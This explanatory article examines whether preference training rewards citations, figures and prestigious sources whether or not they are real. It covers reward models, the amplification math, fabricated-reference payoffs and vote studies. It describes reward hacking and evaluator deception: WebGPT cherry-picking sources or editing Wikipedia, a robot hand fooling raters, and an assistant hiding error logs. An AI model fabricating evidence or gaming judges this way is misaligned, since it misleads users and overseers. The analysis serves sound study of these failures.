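# Citations, statistics and prestigious sources as rewarded features in the preference training of language models

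## Preference training and how answers are judged

A language model is a program that predicts text. It first learns to continue documents, most of them from the web, and researchers call the result a base model. A base model can imitate nearly any kind of writing, including good and bad advice, and it often fails to answer the question it is given. Everything developers do to the model after that is called post-training, and a large part of it is preference training. Judges compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to give more of the sort of answer that wins. The classic version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

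An answer that mentions a study, a university or a percentage looks better supported than one that doesn't, and a hurried judge may prefer it without checking whether the study exists. If judges do this often enough, preference training may teach a model to write answers that look well supported whether or not they are.

### From two answers to a score

Take the question "Does music help people concentrate while they study?" A developer has the model answer it twice. The two answers differ, because a language model picks each next word partly at random. Suppose the first answer is this:

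It depends on the music. Songs with lyrics make reading harder because the words compete with the text. Quiet instrumental music does less harm.

And the second is this:

> It depends on the music. A 2019 University of Cambridge study found that songs with lyrics cut reading comprehension by 23%, because the words compete with the text. Quiet instrumental music does less harm.

The study and its figure are invented for this example. Both answers give the same advice, but the second adds a study, an institution and a percentage. Each of these is an evidence cue, a feature that makes a claim look supported whether or not the support is real. Experimenters prefer to use counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. The pair above differs in three, so experimenters could not tell from a judge's choice which cue had influenced it.

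The judge may be a paid rater, a user of a public website, or another language model instructed to say which answer is better (an AI judge). Interfaces also vary. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that forces a choice. Before training, the eight-point ratings were still reduced to a record of which answer won. Such records are called preference data. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

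Human judges are too slow to score every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It takes in a question and an answer and outputs one number. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a public dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) built their reward model by adding one layer to an existing language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. A reward model of this design works only from the text and cannot open a cited page, though it may have learned enough in earlier training to recognise a famous paper.

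The usual way to get from choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives 2.5 to the answer with the study and 1.5 to the plain one. The gap is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges will pick the answer with the study about 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap.

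Training works back from the judges' recorded choices to the scores. For each choice, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total penalty. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picked the answer with the study and 1.31 if the judge picked the plain one, so the second case leads to a larger correction. Over thousands of pairs, a feature that is more common in the chosen answers can come to raise the score even if nobody meant to reward it.

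Probabilities suit preference data because judges are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. On the rough assumption that every pair was equally hard and ties played no part, people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would match their earlier choices at that rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4. Raters also disagree with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured 0.49 in their raw data, and reached 0.88 only after removing outlying judgements and pairs without a clear winner.

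### Training the policy against the score

Researchers call the language model under training the policy. It answers a large number of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left to itself this would drag the policy anywhere that scores well, so the standard objective includes a charge for moving. Training tries to maximise the average of

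r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where x is the question, y is the answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it began. In words, the objective is reward minus beta times divergence. Suppose an answer scores 2.5 and the policy has become twenty times likelier to give it than the starting model was. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. With β at 0.1 the charge is 0.3 and leaves most of the reward intact. With β at 1 the charge is 3.0, more than the whole reward.

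The reward model's score is a proxy for what developers want. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists what a reward model has to combine into one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's psychology and the layout of the interface. Developers also train the reward model to predict judges' choices, which is a different goal from producing a good policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the measured reward but does worse at what its designers wanted the reward to measure. An example would be a policy that added invented studies because answers with studies score well. Training can also amplify a mild preference among judges into a strong tendency in the policy.

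Developers use several variants of this procedure. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the recorded pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. With AI-generated labels, a language model replaces the human judge and the rest of the procedure stays the same. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets. The mix of human and AI labels used for the newest models is not public.

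### Kinds of citation

The reference to a Cambridge study would be a supporting citation if the study existed and had found that lyrics cut comprehension by 23%. An irrelevant citation points to a real source that neither supports nor contradicts the claim, such as a paper on music and running speed. A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. A statistic can also be true but irrelevant. "A 45-minute album fills 75% of an hour" is correct, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to study with the album on.

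Supporting citations, irrelevant citations, fabricated citations and uninformative statistics can all look equally solid in an answer. A judge can spot an uninformative statistic by thinking briefly about the question, but usually has to look for the source to tell the three kinds of citation apart.

A citation may also support only part of a sentence. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked raters whether a cited page supported all of a sentence, part of it or none of it, with pages that contradict the sentence counted as "none". They used these judgements to compute citation recall, the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence. For example, if two of an answer's four factual sentences are fully supported, recall is 50%, and if three of its five citations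 support their sentences, precision is 60%. Both measures are needed because an answer that cited many irrelevant pages along with the relevant ones would have high recall but low precision.

When Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines in early 2023, citation recall averaged 51.5% and citation precision 74.5%. Those products are long out of date, but one odd result remains relevant. Engines with higher citation precision tended to give answers that people found less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues attribute this to some engines copying closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant. With only four engines, the result is at most a hint that people's impression of usefulness is a poor guide to whether citations support the answers.

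Citations are still useful because they let a reader check a claim against something other than the model's word, and people value that. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) surveyed 200 people and found that those who used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, partly because they could see where the information came from. So a judge who prefers the answer with a source may be choosing well. The second answer about music would be the better one if the Cambridge study were real and had found what the answer claims.

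### Instructions to raters, and the time they take

Paid raters follow written instructions that outsiders seldom see. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best open examples. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five raters judged each pair of answers, ranking them by instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. The guidelines tell raters to "search the internet when they are unsure" about correctness, but don't require a search otherwise. Raters should also prefer an answer that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and choose the shorter of two answers that are otherwise equal. The published guidelines contain no rule about citations.

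Raters in that project also wrote down their reasons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a language model to sort these explanations. By its count, 13.3% mentioned that one answer was better supported, while 0.3% mentioned an authoritative tone. These are the reasons raters gave, and people do not always know what swayed them.

HelpSteer3-Preference, the successor, drew on more than 6,400 raters and has longer instructions. Several of the details bear on citations:

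- Raters may use a search engine to check facts, but only to find public pages without a paywall, which rules out many journal articles. They may not use AI tools.
- Their written explanations must leave out any links they used for checking, so the explanations do not show which sources a rater consulted.
- They skip questions that ask for medical, legal or financial advice, where a reader might want a source most.
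- An answer loses marks for made-up information, but raters weigh the damage that errors do and do not simply count them. In the example from the guidelines, an answer that names the right winner of the Euro 2024 football final, with the wrong date and city, beats an answer that has the date and city right and the winner wrong.

A rater could apply the same logic to a false reference attached to a correct answer and treat it as a minor fault, and the guidelines do not settle whether that would be right.

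Other projects collect opinions without a rubric. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries compared answers under instructions to follow their individual opinion. *JudgmentBench* (2026) was among the more careful projects, allowing raters up to 20 minutes for each evaluation. Its tasks can include reference documents, but raters were allowed to skim them, and they had to choose a winner even when the choice felt like a coin toss.

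He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, had 32 trained annotators judge pairs of chatbot replies. Most judged 100 pairs each, and the ten who worked on both halves of the study judged 200 each. At 20 minutes a pair, 100 pairs would take one person more than 33 hours.

Checking citations is slow even under good conditions. Worledge and colleagues timed raters as they decided whether the citations after a sentence supported it. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than sentences built from direct quotations, and sentences that GPT-4 had written freely, with citations attached afterwards by a separate tool, took about three times as long as the quoted ones. In most of these systems the citation led to a short passage, which the rater only had to read and judge. A rater who sees "a 2019 University of Cambridge study" must first find out whether the study exists and which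 one it is.

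## The argument that unchecked evidence gets rewarded

Checking evidence is slow, so preference data mostly records how well supported an answer looked. The argument that this can teach a model to fake support for its answers has four premises, and a reader can accept some of them without accepting the rest.

*Citations and figures often accompany good answers.* Someone who has looked a question up usually knows more about it, so a judge who is short of time has good reason to favour the answer with sources. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI built a training method on this in *WebGPT* (2021). They trained the language model GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write answers with references, because raters can judge whether sources support a claim much more easily than whether it is true. If citations were unrelated to quality, judges would probably learn to ignore them, and a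 model would gain nothing by adding them.

A judge can see a citation immediately but has to check it to know whether it is genuine. Nakano and colleagues gave WebGPT's raters the quoted passages and didn't require them to research the facts independently, yet a comparison still took about ten minutes on average. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge.

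A reward model learns whatever predicts the judges' choice, because its training loss depends on which answer won and not on why. If the cited answer won because its explanation was clearer, the reward model can learn to score clarity and ignore the citation. But judges who trust sources without opening them will prefer an answer with a citation even when the rest of it is no better, and the reward model will then learn to reward the citation itself.

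*Training makes high-scoring features more common, and the appearance of support is easier to produce than real support.* A model without a search tool has to recall a real paper to cite it, but it can invent one by putting a plausible surname, journal and year in the usual order. Without this premise, the other three would lead to a model that cited real work more often, which many readers would welcome.

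*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gives the clearest current statement of the argument. Naboulsi argues that a fabricated citation "looks exactly as supported as a real one" to a judge who doesn't check, so the judge rewards both alike. The argument doesn't require the model to intend any deception, and Naboulsi expressly makes no claim about strategic deception.

### Warnings from WebGPT onwards

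The concern that training rewards unchecked evidence is about as old as the practice of training models to cite. Nakano and colleagues warned that their own procedure gave models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even where those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into questions. In a test that invites popular misconceptions, WebGPT was asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed. It answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers chose this example to show a failure, and overall WebGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on that test. They also expected its answers to seem more authoritative than GPT-3's, partly because of the citations, and worried that users would rely on them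 too much.

The WebGPT paper also describes a risk from models that can fill in web forms. Such a model might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for itself, and if it ever happened to do this, reinforcement learning would probably make it do so more often. The paper rates this risk as very low for WebGPT, because it could only send search queries and follow links.

WebGPT is a weak precedent for fabricated citations because its references came from a command that copied text from an open page. It could choose a bad source but couldn't make one up. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, which has a similar safeguard. Software confirms that a quote is verbatim, and human raters judge whether it supports the answer. Both systems still have an incentive to choose sources that appeal to raters. The incentive to invent sources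 arises when a model writes references from memory, as a chatbot does when it answers without searching.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) later made the point more general. It lists among the method's fundamental problems that people can be misled, so a policy can game their evaluations. In one of its examples, which involves no text, researchers used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight instead of towards the object, and the raters couldn't tell the difference because they were watching a flat image.

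Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into a theorem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and tends to prefer whatever seems better under that belief. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then favours the policy that looks best to the rater. If that policy isn't actually the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means scoring higher by making the rater overestimate the policy, and overjustification means sacrificing real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. Their example of inflation is an assistant that hides the error messages from a failed software installation. An invented study would also be inflation, while an answer with so many genuine references that nobody can find the advice would be overjustification.

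Lang and colleagues also describe an unrealistic exception in which a perfectly rational rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and so makes no error on average. If the model invented one reference in three, for example, this rater would know that and discount every reference accordingly. Real raters probably bring expectations from books and articles, where most references exist. A reward model trained on their ratings reflects those expectations throughout training, even as the policy changes the proportion of references that are real.

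In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) draw on the study of rhetoric to argue that RLHF makes chatbots more persuasive, partly because their text seems to have no author and so passes for neutral. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested experimentally whether models trained on human feedback learn to mislead their evaluators without anyone intending it.

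### How a mild preference can grow

The size of the effect follows from the training objective, which is reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. This means that r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] has the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

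where ∝ means "is proportional to". In other words, training takes the starting model's answers and reweights each by the exponential of its score divided by β.

Now suppose that every answer comes in two versions, one with an evidence cue and one without, and that the cue adds a bonus b to the score. Suppose also that the starting model adds cues to good and bad answers equally often. The odds of a cue are the share of answers that have it divided by the share that don't, and in this case

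odds after training = odds before training × exp( b / β )

Take b = 0.2. Since sigmoid(0.2) is about 0.55, judges who compared the two versions would pick the one with the cue 55 times in 100, a preference mild enough for a small experiment to miss. If the starting model puts the cue in 10% of its answers, the odds before training are 1 to 9. The rest depends on β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Answers with the cue after training |
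|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

These figures are illustrative, and real training may stop well short of them. In WebGPT's reinforcement learning runs, β was 0.02, on a reward scale where a one-point gap also meant a 73% preference. With b = 0.2, the formula would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and put the cue in more than 99.9% of answers. But Nakano and colleagues stopped training early, after 18 rounds of updates for their largest model, so there is no reason to think the policy reached the formula's optimum.

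Best-of-n sampling has no β to limit it. If the n candidates were tied in everything except the cue, any positive bonus would make the procedure return an answer with the cue whenever at least one candidate had it. With a starting rate of 10%, that would happen 34% of the time for n = 4, 81% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 64. WebGPT's main evaluations used these three values of n. Real candidates differ in many other ways, and a bonus of 0.2 will often be too small to decide the winner.

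Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that holds for any feature an answer either has or lacks, even if scores vary from answer to answer. Training to the optimum makes the feature more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's answers with the feature than among those without it. When β is large, this amounts to comparing average scores. When β is small, a few answers with extreme scores can determine whether the feature becomes more or less common, so it could become rarer even if answers with it score higher on average, provided some answers without it score exceptionally well. Their formula also implies that a feature the starting model never produces stays absent, because the formula multiplies the feature's starting probability, which is zero.

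One study tested the prediction on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Public reward models favoured agreement over correction on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring response from a larger set of candidates increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on prompts where the reward model favoured correction. This is good evidence that the sign of the bonus predicts the direction of the change, but it leaves open whether reward models give citations a bonus at all.

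### When an invented reference pays

So far the calculation treats real and invented references alike. To separate them, suppose that a judge catches an invented reference with probability d. If the judge misses it, the answer gains b over a plain answer with no reference. If the judge catches it, the answer loses L. The average gain is

(1 − d) · b − d · L

which is positive when d is below b / (b + L). With b = 0.2 and L = 1 the threshold is one in six, so inventing references pays if judges catch fewer than one in six of them. A loss of 1 means that the plain answer would win about 73 contests in 100 against an answer with an exposed fake. A rater who saw a false reference attached to a correct answer as a minor fault might impose a loss of only 0.2, and the threshold would then rise to one in two.

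Lang and colleagues derive a similar threshold for their installation example. The assistant gets a higher reward by hiding errors unless the rater is suspicious enough of a log that shows no errors. In their simulations, the assistant changed its behaviour at the threshold the theory predicted.

A genuine reference gains b without the risk, so the policy does better with a real reference whenever it can produce one. How easily it can do so depends on the starting model. Suppose that on an obscure question the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time, an invented reference 9% of the time and a real one 1% of the time. If judges catch one invention in twenty, an invented reference gains 0.14 on average and a real one 0.2. At β = 0.1, their weights rise by factors of 4.1 and 7.4. After training, 67% of answers are plain, 27% contain an invented reference and between 5% and 6% contain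 a real one. The share of real references grew faster, but the share of invented ones still tripled because the starting model was much more likely to produce them.

If judges catch 30% of inventions instead, an invented reference loses 0.16 on average and its share falls from 9% to below 2%. The same training procedure can therefore increase or reduce fabrication, depending on how often judges notice it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which RLHF and related methods reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This may be partly because judges can often recognise those without looking anything up.

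The threshold of one in six assumes that the reward model can give real and invented references different scores. A reward model that works only from the text may be unable to tell them apart. It would then give both the same average score, and the penalty for invented references would also lower the score of real ones. Suppose that one reference in ten in the preference data is invented and that judges catch every one. The average bonus for a reference is then 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08. This is still positive, so the policy would gain by inventing references even though the judges made no mistakes.

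Recording only the winner of each comparison also weakens the penalty for invented evidence. However serious a judge considers an invented study, the judge can only mark the answer as the loser. Suppose an answer with a detected fake always loses and one with an undetected fake wins 55% of the time. Answers with fakes then win more than half their comparisons until judges catch about one fake in eleven. Shapira and colleagues describe an opposite effect. The Bradley-Terry model depends on the average log-odds across pairs, so a few fakes that nearly every judge rejects can outweigh many narrow wins.

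Other simplifications affect the size of the result more than its direction. The bonus and the detection rate surely differ between medical questions and questions about music. Starting models probably don't spread cues evenly across good and bad answers. Developers may also collect new preference data during training, and judges who have seen a few invented studies may start to check more.

### Other explanations and what they predict

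A model that invents references may not have learned to do so from its judges. At least five other explanations could account for part of what the argument describes, and they make different predictions.

Judges may prefer answers with citations simply because those answers are better. If so, most of the preference should vanish when experimenters hold the content of the answer fixed, and it should survive when judges check the sources. Even with the content fixed, judges could reasonably prefer a supporting citation to none, so comparisons with irrelevant and fabricated citations are more informative. If judges like those as much as supporting ones, quality cannot explain the preference. If training rewards quality, it may produce more citations, but the share that support their claims shouldn't fall.

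Imitation could also explain fabricated references. Pretraining text includes a great deal of scholarly writing, in which certain kinds of sentence end with a reference, so a base model that predicts such text well will produce references of its own. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) opens with non-existent article titles as an example of the false information that models generate, and argues that good text prediction leads to some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. If imitation were the only cause, fabricated references would be common before any preference training, especially in response to prompts that resemble a journal article or a legal brief. The reward argument is compatible with this, since preference training needs some invented references to reinforce, but it also predicts that a preference-trained model will fabricate more than its base model.

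Models may also fabricate sources because post-training teaches them to do what users ask, and a user who asks for five sources will probably get five. If so, fabrication should be concentrated in answers to requests for sources and rare elsewhere. If the reward argument is right, models should also add references nobody asked for, provided that judges like them. The two explanations are hard to separate because judges also reward obedience. Naboulsi, who compared released base and post-trained models, concedes that instruction-following alone could explain the results.

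The most common explanation for fabricated citations is that the model cannot recall the reference and produces something plausible instead. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and got three different wrong answers. They also prove that for facts with no pattern to learn from, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes a calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the actual frequencies, and a model could make fewer errors than this by answering "I don't know" often enough. For citations, the result suggests that models should fabricate more often when the work is obscure and less often when they can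 search, whatever the judges prefer.

Naboulsi compares questions whose real source is obscure with questions that have no source, to test whether invented references come from poor recall or from reward. A model that fails to recall sources should invent references about equally often on both, since it can't produce a genuine one in either case. If the model learned to fabricate from rewards, Naboulsi expects it to treat the two kinds of question differently, because an honest answer would name the obscure source in one case and admit that there is none in the other. This prediction seems shaky, because a judge who never checks can't tell which questions have a real source and would reward an invented reference equally on both.

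The fault may also lie in how developers test their models. Kalai and colleagues note that many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 90% likely to be right.

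The arithmetic is the same as for invented references, except that the chance of being right replaces the chance of escaping notice. But a benchmark grader normally has the right answer, so a bluff scores only if it is true, while a preference judge who doesn't check may reward a false one. The difference is smaller for benchmarks graded by a language model because, as Kalai and colleagues note, such graders sometimes mark wrong answers as correct.

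If the reward argument is right, models should invent details that look like evidence more often than other details, and this gap should shrink when judges start to check sources, even if the benchmarks stay the same. If benchmark scoring were the main cause, models would invent specific details of every kind, including dates and names that lend an answer no authority, and would do so less once benchmarks penalised wrong answers.

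These explanations can all be partly true. Imitation and poor recall affect how often the starting model invents a reference (π₀ in the formula), and the judges' preferences affect how much training multiplies that rate. Counting fabricated references in a finished model cannot separate the two effects. Naboulsi concludes that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training and tests whether fabrication changes with it.

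## What people's votes show

The calculations above assumed a bonus for evidence cues. Researchers have tried to estimate the actual bonus from records of which answers people chose. They have mostly studied citations, which a program can count easily.

### Estimating the weight of a citation

A reward model computes an answer's score from the whole text, and it is hard to see which features it used. A regression replaces that score with a short sum: the general strength of the chatbot that wrote the answer, plus a weight for each feature the researchers chose to count. With two features, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

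P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( s(A) − s(B) + w₁ · Δcitations + w₂ · Δlength )

Here s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the two chatbots, Δ is the difference between the two answers, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. A computer fits the strengths and weights to the recorded votes much as it would train a reward model, but it adjusts a few dozen numbers instead of billions.

Researchers usually divide each difference by its standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical gap between two answers rather than a single citation.

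The formula includes the chatbots' strengths because a chatbot that cites heavily may also reason well, and its wins would otherwise make citations look attractive. With the strengths included, w₁ depends on whether a chatbot does better against a given opponent when it cites more than usual. Length can also distort w₁ unless it has its own term.

### Votes on chatbots that search the web

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a tab where both chatbots could search the web. Between March and May 2025 they collected 12,652 votes on 13 models from users worldwide. Three experts judged 100 of the same pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time. The researchers treat the winning answer as the one that suited the user, not necessarily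 the correct one.

The weight on the number of citations was 0.209, and the weight on length was 0.334. If these weights are per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation ahead in citations wins about 55% of otherwise even matchups, and an answer one standard deviation ahead in length wins about 58%. The earlier calculations assumed a similar bonus of 0.2, but for having a cue at all. Search Arena's answers averaged between four and seven citations, depending on the type of request, so the citation weight there mostly reflects the difference between some citations and more. That weight was largest when users asked for analysis and not significant when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging.

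Longer answers have room for more citations, so the estimate of 0.209 may partly reflect length if the regression did not control for it. Miroyan and colleagues do not state that it did. Their appendices describe one regression with a term for length and another with a term for citation count. They also fitted a regression with length, citation count and source types together, but used it only to adjust the chatbots' scores and reported no weights from it. The adjustment brought the scores closer together, which suggests that these features account for part of the gap between chatbots.

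Length probably explains some of the weight on citations and could conceivably explain all of it. When weights are small, a feature with no influence of its own gets a weight roughly equal to the omitted feature's weight times the correlation between the two. If voters cared about length (weight 0.334) and not about citations, a correlation of about 0.6 would be enough to give citations a weight of about 0.2.

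Of two versions of Sonar Pro, a model from the AI search company Perplexity, the one that takes in more search results won 63.9% of its contests and the other won 57.6%. The higher-scoring version also wrote longer answers and cited more sources, so any of these three differences could explain its lead. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet two of the three highest-scoring chatbots were reasoning models, so a chatbot evidently doesn't need the most citations to score well.

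Miroyan and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. On the ordinary Chatbot Arena, where they hid the inline citations, the version with search won 143 of the 299 votes that weren't ties (48%). In Search Arena, the version without search faced other chatbots that searched and showed their citations, and those chatbots won 126 of the 216 votes that weren't ties (58%). These results are consistent with visible citations winning votes, but the opponents and questions also differed. Search may simply have been more useful for the questions people asked in Search Arena.

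### Do voters reward citations that support nothing?

To see whether accuracy mattered, Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 100 conversations for each of eight types of request and downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages. They had a smaller Gemini model split each answer into claims with their citations, then label each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. In a regression of people's votes on the number of citations with each label, supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect.

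Among the vote analyses, the Search Arena result is the most direct evidence for the argument that training rewards unchecked support, because people who were only choosing better answers would be unlikely to favour irrelevant citations. The negative correlation that Liu and colleagues found across four search engines was an earlier sign of possible trouble of the same kind. Search Arena has far more data and compares individual answers, but its result is milder, since supporting citations did count in an answer's favour.

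The two weights are limited evidence about citations because they may partly reflect answer length. An answer with ten citations, whether irrelevant or supporting, usually makes more claims than an answer with two, and voters may like it for being fuller. If both weights reflected length, they would be roughly similar, as they are here. Miroyan and colleagues do not state that this regression holds length fixed.

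The labels are also coarse, with none for a page that supports part of a claim, although Liu and colleagues had used one. When Miroyan and colleagues inspected the citations labelled irrelevant, they found that some led to loosely related sources and others were attached to claims that went slightly beyond the page's content. A reader might reasonably find such pages useful. If the Gemini model also mislabelled some supporting pages as irrelevant, its mistakes would have made the two weights more similar. Human experts checked a subset of the labels, but the paper gives no error rate.

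The scaling complicates the comparison in the other direction. Suppose two answers typically differ by six supporting citations but only three irrelevant ones. Weights of 0.29 and 0.27 would then mean about 0.05 for each supporting citation and 0.09 for each irrelevant one, so an irrelevant citation would help an answer more than a supporting one. The result for contradicting citations is the hardest to interpret. If they were rare in the 800 or so conversations, the regression could easily have missed a real penalty.

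### Which sites voters favour

Miroyan and colleagues also sorted the cited sites into groups and estimated a weight for each, this time controlling for the number of citations. Technology sites such as Stack Overflow had a weight of 0.073, community sites such as Substack 0.061, and social media such as TikTok 0.057. Wikipedia had a weight of −0.071. These weights are small, since a weight of 0.07 raises a response's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 52%.

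The researchers examined rejected answers that cited Wikipedia and found two likely reasons for the penalty. The articles were often long and broad, with little that addressed the question directly, and they were poorly suited to questions about current events. In one example about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet's sports section, which had newer information. Voters in that case may have chosen the better answer without considering Wikipedia's reputation.

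These weights are little help in judging whether people defer to prestigious sources. The text reports no values for government sites, university sites or academic journals. A site's weight can also depend on the question, because a good answer about a programming error will often cite Stack Overflow.

### Votes by researchers

Votes by specialists gave a different result. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed two datasets in which researchers compared answers to scientific questions. They used 12,249 comparisons of answers from 23 models in SciArena, excluding ties and pairs in which either answer lacked citations, and 169 comparisons in ResearchQA, all between the same two models. Voters in both datasets had access to the cited sources.

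Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates an average weight for each feature while allowing for differences between groups, such as models or subject areas. They included terms for length and for how much of an answer's content its rival lacked. They also separated the number of citations from their diversity, defined as

diversity = − Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0, and one that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2.

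The researchers who voted preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. On SciArena, an answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if its citations were one standard deviation more diverse than the other answer's, and 3.5 points less likely to win if it had one standard deviation more of them. On ResearchQA, diversity raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points and number lowered it by 6.5. The ResearchQA estimates are imprecise because there were so few comparisons, and the 95% interval for the number of citations runs from −12.9 points to just below zero.

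The weight on number of citations holds diversity fixed, so the penalty is clearest for repeated citations to the same sources and does not show that experts dislike citations in general. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. Citing each paper twice would double its number of citations without changing its diversity, and the regression predicts that it would lose votes. Citing eight papers once each would also double the number but raise diversity to 3, and the two changes would have opposite effects on votes. Adding the two estimates suggests that an answer one standard deviation ahead on both measures would lose roughly 1.8 points on SciArena and gain roughly 5.2 on ResearchQA.

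In ResearchQA, some answers also had a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that no citation pointed to. An answer with one standard deviation more of these mismatches than its competitor was 10.1 points less likely to win. Hou and colleagues suggest that invented citations may cause some mismatches. A careful reader can notice a mismatch without opening any source, so the penalty doesn't show that voters checked what the sources said.

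### Four AI judges on the same answers

Hou and colleagues then gave the same pairs to four AI judges, showing each pair in both orders. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general-purpose language models, and Skywork was trained specifically to judge answers. Hou and colleagues told the judges to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and the appropriate use of citations, but the judges couldn't open the sources. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when it is one standard deviation ahead of the other answer on each feature. Figures in parentheses are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

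| Judge | Diversity, SciArena | Number, SciArena | Diversity, ResearchQA | Number, ResearchQA | Mismatches, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | +11.7 | −6.5 | −10.1 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +7.8 | (+0.7) | (+0.1) |
| Gemma | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +8.8 | (+1.5) | (−2.3) |
| Qwen | +6.2 | (−0.4) | (+4.4) | (−0.7) | (+0.4) |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | (+0.3) | (−2.3) | (+1.2) |

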